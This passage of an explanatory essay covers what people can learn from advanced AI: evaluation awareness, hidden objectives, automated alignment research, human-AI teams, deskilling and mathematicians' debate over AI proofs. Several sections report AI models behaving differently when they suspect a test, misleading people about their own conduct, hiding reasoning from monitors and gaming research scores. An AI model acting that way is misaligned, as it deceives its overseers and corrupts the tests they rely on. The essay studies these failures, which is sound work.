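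A person who learned about Mythos 5 by asking it questions would therefore have expected it to hold back in situations where it often attacked. A Go player who gets a misleading answer from a program can find out by playing the move, but testing Mythos 5's answer the same way could mean letting an attack go ahead.

Kim and colleagues want models to teach people through conversation, but they say this method is less suitable for high-stakes cases in which a model may be deceptive. A conversation may never touch on the behaviour that matters. They think methods that inspect the network's internal workings may suit those cases better.

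Kim and colleagues propose what they call open-model surgery, in which researchers would talk to a model while changing its internal workings and ask it to explain what had changed. They might cut a connection, for example, or strengthen an activation. Kim and colleagues compare this to brain surgery on a patient who is awake and talking. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with whatever the researchers were doing to it, which should be harder than lying in an ordinary conversation. This is still only a proposal, and it depends on the researchers knowing what each change ought to do. With current interpretability methods, they cannot predict that for most of a large model.

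### Models that suspect a test

KataGo played the same way whether or not Pelrine was testing it. Recent language models often consider whether someone is testing them, so researchers can't be sure that what they learn from a test applies outside it.

According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider this without believing it or acting differently, so the figure does not mean that 96% of the results are wrong.

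Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to capturing an effect on behaviour. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. Mythos 5.2 did so in 43% of its transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. The LessWrong user cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company says almost nothing about how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because without the direction of the effect a reader cannot tell whether the audit made the model look better or worse than it is.

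In one case, OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. What the models thought the tests were about may partly explain this.

In the same study, the models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. Researchers can therefore still use tests to learn which of two models is likely to behave better, even if they cannot rely on the exact rates. OpenAI adds that it has to keep making the tests more realistic, because newer models detect artificial details that older ones missed.

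People may also have less of a model's reasoning to read. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about six minutes, according to 凤凰网科技. Someone trying to learn from a solution without written steps would see only the answer.

### A strategy does not reveal an aim

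People can learn a lot about how a machine does a task and still not know its goal. Dharna and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter. It might put things away properly, or push them under tables and into the wrong cabinets. Someone who saw only the tidy rooms could pick up useful ideas about tidying in either case, but would have to look under the tables to find out which the robot had done.

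The same training shapes both a model's aims and its methods. Dharna and colleagues argue that the process that leads a program to a brilliant discovery also leads it to exploit loopholes in its reward. Teaching people something true and useful is therefore weak evidence that a model's aims are good, because a model that pursued only high scores would also teach well wherever people could check the lesson.

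But people often don't need to know the aim. The Riemann proof is valid whatever Claude's motives were, because checking it doesn't involve them. Pelrine could use the ring attack without knowing anything about the attacker except that it won. The objection is much weaker when people want one idea they can verify than when they want to trust the machine afterwards.

Researchers can also study a model's aims directly. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, failed. The result shows that people can sometimes discover a model's aim, at least when someone has put it there on purpose. Unlike real auditors, the teams could check their answers with someone who knew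 the objective.

### Findings that are dangerous to share

The Go programs helped professionals partly because everyone could run them and discuss what they found. Some machine discoveries would do harm if they spread in the same way.

In a joint statement in December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the findings do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics.

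In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published detailed descriptions of its attacks on HAWK and the reduced version of AES in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), because the attacks did not affect any system in use. Outside cryptographers could then check the attacks and learn from them, whereas only a small group can do so with the December findings.

So secrecy limits who learns, but people can still act. To protect its customers, a bank needs to know that it should change to the new standards, but not how the attack works. It can use the answer while others keep the strategy and the principle secret. OpenAI and Anthropic have brought their own change forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

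Attackers can learn something even from the bare news that a weakness exists. Timothy Gowers's first hint for the unit distance problem was to look for a counterexample, and this news is the same kind of hint. A capable rival learns from it that the search is worth the money. The companies could hardly have avoided this, since they also had to give people a reason to hurry.

The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The agency did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The companies defend further testing, arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

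Many AI safety findings are detailed accounts of how a model fails, which help both the people who repair the model and the people who want to misuse it. Openness about how the ring attack worked let David Wu start repairing KataGo, but it also let amateurs start beating it. In a board game, openness was worth those losses.

### Years to learn, months between models

Professional Go players took years to learn from the programs, and AI models now change much faster. The model in AISI's security incident of July 2026 was Mythos 5, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 by the middle of November. If a researcher took two years to understand one model, it would no longer be in use by the time they finished.

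How much this matters depends on what the researcher learned. A list of one model's habits will soon be out of date, but a principle may stay useful. Several Go programs were vulnerable to ring attacks, even after a change in the type of network, so people who had learned the attack on one program could use it against others. Learning can also be quick once somebody has found a short description of the idea. Ophthalmologists needed 15 minutes to learn the differences between men's and women's retinas, although the researchers had spent much longer working out what to teach.

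The delay in Go also came from a lack of access, since players hardly improved until they had programs they could run and query. Safety researchers inside AI companies have that kind of access from the start, but outside researchers often do not.

Even so, people probably couldn't keep up if models kept improving at this rate and every lesson took months to extract. Many researchers have concluded that AI should do much of the safety research. In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, says that companies fear humanity will otherwise fall far behind. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, hopes to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well.

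Leike's plan would solve the problem of speed by giving up some of the learning. It also depends heavily on trust, which people would have to establish using the same imperfect tests.

### Alignment research run by AI

Anthropic has tried out this kind of research on a problem that resembles the supervision of superhuman AI. A weak model acts as teacher and a stronger model as student, and the researcher has to get the student to perform as well as it can with only the weak teacher's guidance. The measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

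PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60 and the student could reach 80 with perfect training, a student that reaches 70 has a PGR of 0.5.

According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days improving four of the most promising existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A group of Claude agents then worked for five more days, a total of 800 hours across the agents, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, who ran the experiment, conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating research of this kind is already practical.

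The method did not carry over equally well elsewhere, so anyone who looked only at the 0.97 would have badly overestimated its usefulness. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on code, and no significant improvement when Anthropic tried the method on one of its production models. The agents also tried to game the score.

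This shows why it matters what people learn from such research. The agents gave Anthropic a training method that worked on two small models. A researcher who understood why it worked would have had some basis for predicting whether it would also work on a large one. Without that understanding, Anthropic could find out only by trying the method on a large model.

A later experiment went better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model with it for about half an hour and used the benchmark results to improve the method. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models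 up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and did worse than the best agents. Eight hours is very little time for research, so this does not show that the agents have better ideas than researchers who have months to work. But giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from did not improve their results, which suggests that the agents did not need expert help on these tasks.

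These results show how well the methods work, but a method that works well can be as hard to understand as a good chess move. One way to test whether people had learned from the agents would be to have the 28 researchers study the winning methods, then design a method for an eleventh kind of bad behaviour without Claude's help. If they did better than researchers who had not studied the methods, they would have learned at least a strategy. If they could also predict which models a method would fail on, they would have learned a principle, as Will Sawin did from the unit distance disproof.

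Chen and colleagues chose problems that have benchmarks, which they contrast with hard-to-supervise tasks such as eliciting latent knowledge. They cite Bowkis et al., who argue that automated researchers could be dangerous on such tasks because people's flawed judgement would let errors through. A benchmark avoids this problem as long as it measures the right thing.

Deciding what to measure may be the hardest part of applying these gains to AI safety. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates running experiments from the conceptual work of deciding what alignment should mean and how to measure it. Cotton-Barratt expects AI to take over the experiments fairly easily, and he counts benchmark design as conceptual work. If he is right, people could soon have many methods that score well but would still have to work out, alone or with an AI they cannot fully check,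 whether the scores mean that a model is safe.

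## What would count as a joint human and AI achievement

The Claude agents that beat 28 alignment researchers did no better when they started from the researchers' ideas. People had chosen the problems and built the benchmarks, but the experts added nothing measurable to the winning methods. Whether a result like this is a joint achievement depends on what the people must have done, and there are three reasonable standards:

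- To pass the team test, the person and the machine must do better together than either would alone.
- To pass the contribution test, the person must have supplied something the result needed.
- To pass the understanding test, the person must be able to explain or extend the result afterwards.

A result can pass some of these tests and fail others. Levent Alpöge had no proof of the Riemann hypothesis without Claude, and nobody has shown that Claude would have found one without him, so the pair probably pass the team test. He probably passes the contribution test too, because he chose the older argument the proof builds on. But he failed the understanding test, because when he announced the proof he could not explain the parts Claude had worked out. The nine mathematicians who rewrote the unit distance disproof could explain and extend it, but they failed the contribution test because they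 had played no part in finding it.

### Human-computer teams in chess

In 1998 Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each could consult a computer during the games. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) reports that Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. With computers, they drew 3–3, because the computers removed Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

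Organisers later held "freestyle" tournaments, open to people, programs and "centaurs", teams in which a person consults a program and makes the final decision. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) counts eight of these tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Centaurs consistently came first, although programs were already stronger than any person. According to Kasparov, the winners in 2005 were two amateurs with three computers, who beat grandmasters with computers of their own. The amateurs evidently won by managing their programs better.

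The tournaments were not controlled experiments, since entrants chose their own partners and equipment. To study teams more closely, Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated them. A program called Maia, which imitates strong amateurs, stood in for the person, and a version of Leela Chess Zero was the machine. When the two disagreed about a move, a "manager" chose between them. The team had synergy if

average team score > the larger of the two partners' average scores alone

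where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With partners of similar strength, the scores against another program were:

| Player or team | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Team managed by a chess program looking one move ahead | 0.478 |
| Team managed by the same program looking further ahead (best result) | 0.501 |
| Team with a manager trained only to choose between the partners | 0.544 |
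| Team whose manager could simulate how each game would continue | 0.799 |

The chess program was a far better player than either partner, and at its deepest setting would have scored 0.942 by itself. It still made worse choices than the trained manager, probably because it evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, without accounting for what its partners would do next, as a good manager must.

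The researchers then kept Maia the same and paired it with stronger versions of Leela. The benefit of teamwork shrank, and with the two strongest versions, the team did not beat Leela playing alone under either realistic manager. Only the manager that could simulate the rest of the game still found moves where Maia helped, and that manager knew how the opponent would reply, which no real player knows.

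This is probably why centaurs lost their advantage. Chess programs have improved greatly since 2008, so a person who overrules one now will usually choose a worse move. The person may still be right in some positions, but has to know which ones.

### Teams in other kinds of work

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments across many tasks by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, found that human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the two partners alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The teams did better than people working without AI, by 0.64 standard deviations. A company that only compares its staff before and after they get an AI tool could see a large improvement and miss that the tool would have done better by itself.

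Two of the experiments show how the result depends on who is better to begin with:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People judging hotel reviews would have scored 73% if they had always accepted the AI's answer. They scored 69% because they overruled the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The people identifying birds were better than the AI and seem to have known when to ignore it. Across the meta-analysis, teams tended to gain when the person was the stronger partner and lose when the AI was.

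Most of these experiments asked people to make decisions. Tasks such as writing looked more promising, but they supplied only about a tenth of the comparisons. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they mostly used AI much weaker than today's. A better model can give a person better help, but it also raises the score the team has to beat.

Some newer results are more favourable. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which people and AI together assessed systematic reviews with 89% to 96% accuracy, better than either alone. *CentaurEval* (2025) uses programming problems designed to bring out the value of collaboration. Of its 15 best participants, 12 said they had relied on the AI for strategy, and their logs show them working out an approach with it. Such problems can show that good teamwork is possible, but not how common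 it is in ordinary programming.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that developers should test AI systems in teams with people much more often. Benchmarks influence what developers build, and most of them compare an AI working alone with a person working alone, so developers are rewarded for building systems that replace people. A more accurate system can make a team perform worse if people find it harder to predict when the system will be wrong.

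They would measure how well the team does the task, how smoothly the partners work together, and how the collaboration affects the person, including how much they learn and whether they feel in control. Because testing with real people is slow and expensive, they suggest starting with ordinary benchmarks, then using simulated people, and finally real participants for systems close to release. They admit that simulated people probably show too little fatigue and bias.

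The effect on the person may matter most in this proposal. If a model is much better than its partner, the easiest way to raise the team's score is to have the person accept everything it suggests. Developers who measured only the team's results would then be building replacements for people again. In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) make a related case for training AI to complement rather than imitate people, whose preferences may change as they work with it.

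### Finding out whether the person was needed

A person and an AI can do better together than either does alone without anyone knowing what the person contributed. The most direct way to find out is to run the AI again without the person's suggestion. If it still succeeds, the suggestion wasn't necessary.

Whether a result counts as a joint achievement will often be a matter of degree. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts by itself and 60% with a hint. The hint was clearly valuable, even though the model could sometimes succeed without it. Timothy Gowers's idea of measuring a proof's difficulty in bits of hints could help quantify that value. The success rates have to be measured on the same model that produced the result, because a later one may have been trained on the published solution.

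*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) divides research into four stages and identifies who or what made the material contribution at each. The stages are meant to describe how people and AI worked, but they are also useful for assigning credit, because a person may have chosen the question and explained the answer while a machine did everything in between.

The mathematician Qi Guo proposes a stricter rule in *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026). Guo would subtract every part of a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and give credit only for what remains, such as a decisive observation or a new concept. A university could use this rule to see what a mathematician can add to the tools it already has. But it is a poor way to judge an achievement, because a lemma that earns credit now could earn none within a year, after a new model comes out.

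A very loose rule, by contrast, could count every AI proof as a joint achievement, because models learn from human mathematics and people posed most of the famous problems. To separate joint achievements from others, the test has to require that a person contributed something to the particular result.

### Losing a skill, or never learning it

People who work with a machine may also end up less able to work without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that points out possible growths, then used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three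 months before and after its introduction:

| | Examinations | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |

The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so it is worrying that a few months with AI might have made them less observant.

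The study can't establish that AI was the cause, because every centre introduced it, leaving no comparison group. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a smaller share than before the centres introduced it. Either the AI was little help or something else had changed, such as the patients or the workload.

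*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, gives stronger evidence that AI can keep people from learning a skill in the first place, because it reports a randomised experiment. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey took part. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed some mathematics, the students practised, and then they took an exam without help. Some classes practised with ordinary GPT-4, some with a tutoring version, and some with only their books and notes.

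| | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The tutoring version had correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, and it gave hints instead of answers. That prevented the harm, but although students did far better in practice, their exam results did not improve. Students who had used ordinary GPT-4 did not realise that they had learned less.

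Both studies used AI systems that are now old, and the GRE experiment found that newer models can teach well when that is their task. A fall in unaided skill may also be acceptable if the machine is always available and works better than a person, but someone who has to catch its mistakes needs enough skill to notice them. If that skill fades, the team gets worse even while the machine is working.

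### What mathematicians want from a proof

In mathematics, the understanding test has become part of a public argument about the subject's purpose. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but object to companies using such problems as benchmarks.

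The medallists argue that famous problems were valuable partly because of what people had to learn to solve them. A solution was a sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. If a machine supplies the answer, nobody may do that work. The medallists fear that mass-producing solutions could "destroy fertile ground" and disrupt the way mathematicians pass on ideas. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* reports that one of them, Hugo Duminil-Copin, compares it to dropping someone on the summit of Everest from the air.

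A story from Timothy Gowers, who did not sign, shows what a person can gain from a problem they never solve. At about 11 he tried to prove the first case of Fermat's Last Theorem, that two positive cubes never add up to another cube. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those:

- Cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- Differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- Differences again: 12, 18, 24
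- And again: 6, 6

He found that the successive differences of *n*th powers always end in a constant row, equal to *n*! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). This did not prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but it taught him something a finished proof would not have, and he understood the subject much better when he met it later at school or university.

Terence Tao, one of the signatories, had made a fuller argument in August in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026). He lists several aims of mathematics, including solving problems, building theories and training students. In the past, progress on one aim usually helped the others, so mathematicians could reward solved problems and still advance the rest. Tao expects this to fail if AI companies pursue only solutions. He cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

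Tao would extend the aim of problem-solving to five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, digesting and accepting it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. AI has sped up the early stages most, so unexplained proofs will pile up. A website of Erdős's problems already has dozens of AI proofs, many of which no expert has offered to check and vouch for. This is evidence of a backlog, but it does not yet show that mathematicians understand less than they did.

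He also warns that a proof can be too well written. In a human proof, a careful lemma or an apologetic remark shows where the author struggled, and so where a reader should slow down. An AI may make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones.

Tao concludes that authors should publish a result only if they can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. By this rule, the Riemann proof was not ready for publication when Alpöge announced it, no matter how many proof checkers had approved it. That seems harsh for a theorem that others could use immediately. One compromise would be to put such proofs in a registry of formal proofs, since several of a registry's functions do not require an explanation, and keep journals for results that someone can explain.

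In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Gowers agrees with much of the medallists' statement but not with its ranking of aims. He explains that some mathematicians seek understanding in order to solve problems and others do the reverse, and he does not want to tell either group that its motives are wrong. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, points out in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that universities and journals had long rewarded people for producing papers, so mathematicians helped to create the target that AI companies are now meeting.

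### Who should be the author

Authorship combines credit and responsibility for a result, and AI has made the two easier to separate. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, reserves both for people. It would require authors to disclose their tools, find and credit earlier work, and answer for every error. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) adds that authors should understand the result well enough to explain, defend and correct it.

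Some mathematicians refused to sign the declaration because they would credit an AI system that produced a valid proof. Michael Harris, who helped write it, replies in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* that human authorship is a political position and does not follow from a universal definition of an author. Physicists have made similar choices. One large collaboration at Stanford decided in 1988, years before its detector measured anything, that every physicist in the group would be an author of its physics papers. The engineers would also be authors of the first paper, according to Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really*.

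OpenAI's paper on the unit distance problem lists only the company as its author. OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck objected when a blogger singled out the people who had prompted the model and checked its proof, because many others had made the result possible. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) accepts company authorship for that paper, but notes that most publishers forbid listing an AI tool as an author because it cannot take responsibility.

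Part of this disagreement would disappear if papers listed credit and responsibility separately. A paper could state that a model found the proof and name the people who vouch for it. Those people would need to pass the understanding test but not the contribution test. Readers would know whom to ask about a mistake, and the paper would not have to credit a person with finding the proof.

That would not help a university decide whom to hire. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) sees journals moving towards judging the mathematics regardless of how much AI contributed. Hiring committees have long relied on journals to identify good mathematicians, so they will need another method. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) recommend talks, discussions and oral examinations. These test understanding directly, but a committee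 can assess far fewer people this way than by counting papers.

### A cure that nobody understands

The Oxford mathematician András Juhász asks readers to imagine cancer researchers turning down a cure because AI had found it and they valued the slow work of experiment. Almost everyone would think they were wrong. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues that mathematicians who want to keep AI away from certain problems are in much the same position. If the problems matter to the public, delay does harm, but if they don't, it is hard to say why the public should pay for the work.

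Doctors have often used treatments before anyone understood how they worked. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. Trials can show that a drug is safe and effective without explaining why, much as a formal check can show that a theorem is true.

People also depend every day on knowledge they do not have themselves. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, notes in the same pair of responses as Doğan that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully digested. Finding longitude at sea was once a great scientific problem. Now anyone can do it with GPS, and few people regret losing the old skill.

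This is a good argument against refusing a cure or a theorem, but it does not show that understanding is unnecessary. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, replies that people who lack understanding often cannot tell what they need to know, so they ask the wrong questions. For example, *From Formulation to Articulation* points out that in information theory, the study of how to compress and transmit data, engineers often need the construction behind a theorem to adapt it to real equipment. Learning only that the theorem is true may not help them much.

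In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) go further and argue that an answer is not a solution until people have a proof they can understand. This is partly a dispute about the word "solution". A computer-checked proof is enough for someone who needs to know whether a theorem is true, but someone who wants to prove the next theorem may also need to understand the proof.

Juhász's position is also closer to his opponents' than the cancer example suggests. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, and he expects AI to produce readable proofs that they can study. The two sides would disagree most about a correct and useful proof that nobody can read.

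### Who is left to object

Relying on an expert differs from relying on a machine that nobody understands. A patient who does not understand a treatment can ask a second doctor, and a regulator can question the company that makes it. Most drivers could not explain GPS, but many engineers can. Nguyen mentions the classification of finite simple groups as a proof too long for any individual to absorb fully, but there are people who each know part of it. In all these cases somebody can notice a mistake and object. If no person understands a result, people can object only with the help of another machine.

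Jan Kulveit and other researchers described a wider version of this worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do that work better and more cheaply, each organisation has a reason to use it, and people slowly lose their influence. This could happen without any AI system seizing power, and each step may look sensible at the time.

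The Leiden Declaration describes how this could happen in mathematics. Companies and funders may favour questions that suit automation over those that experts think important. Universities short of money may accept collaborations on the companies' terms. As fewer people learn a field deeply, fewer can say that its research is going in the wrong direction.

This is a forecast, and the colonoscopy and classroom studies are only weak evidence for it. They show that some people may lose or fail to gain particular skills, which falls far short of showing that society would lose control of its institutions. Understanding also does not guarantee influence. For example, a mathematician who can explain every line of an AI proof still has no vote on what the company that built the AI does next.

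The worry is still a reason to care about understanding, even for people who don't enjoy mathematics. Taking it seriously doesn't mean giving up the benefits of AI. A hospital could use an unexplained cure once trials showed that it worked, while researchers tried to find out why. Hospitals could also have doctors do some examinations without AI and track how many growths they find, so that any loss of skill would be noticed before anyone had to depend on that skill.
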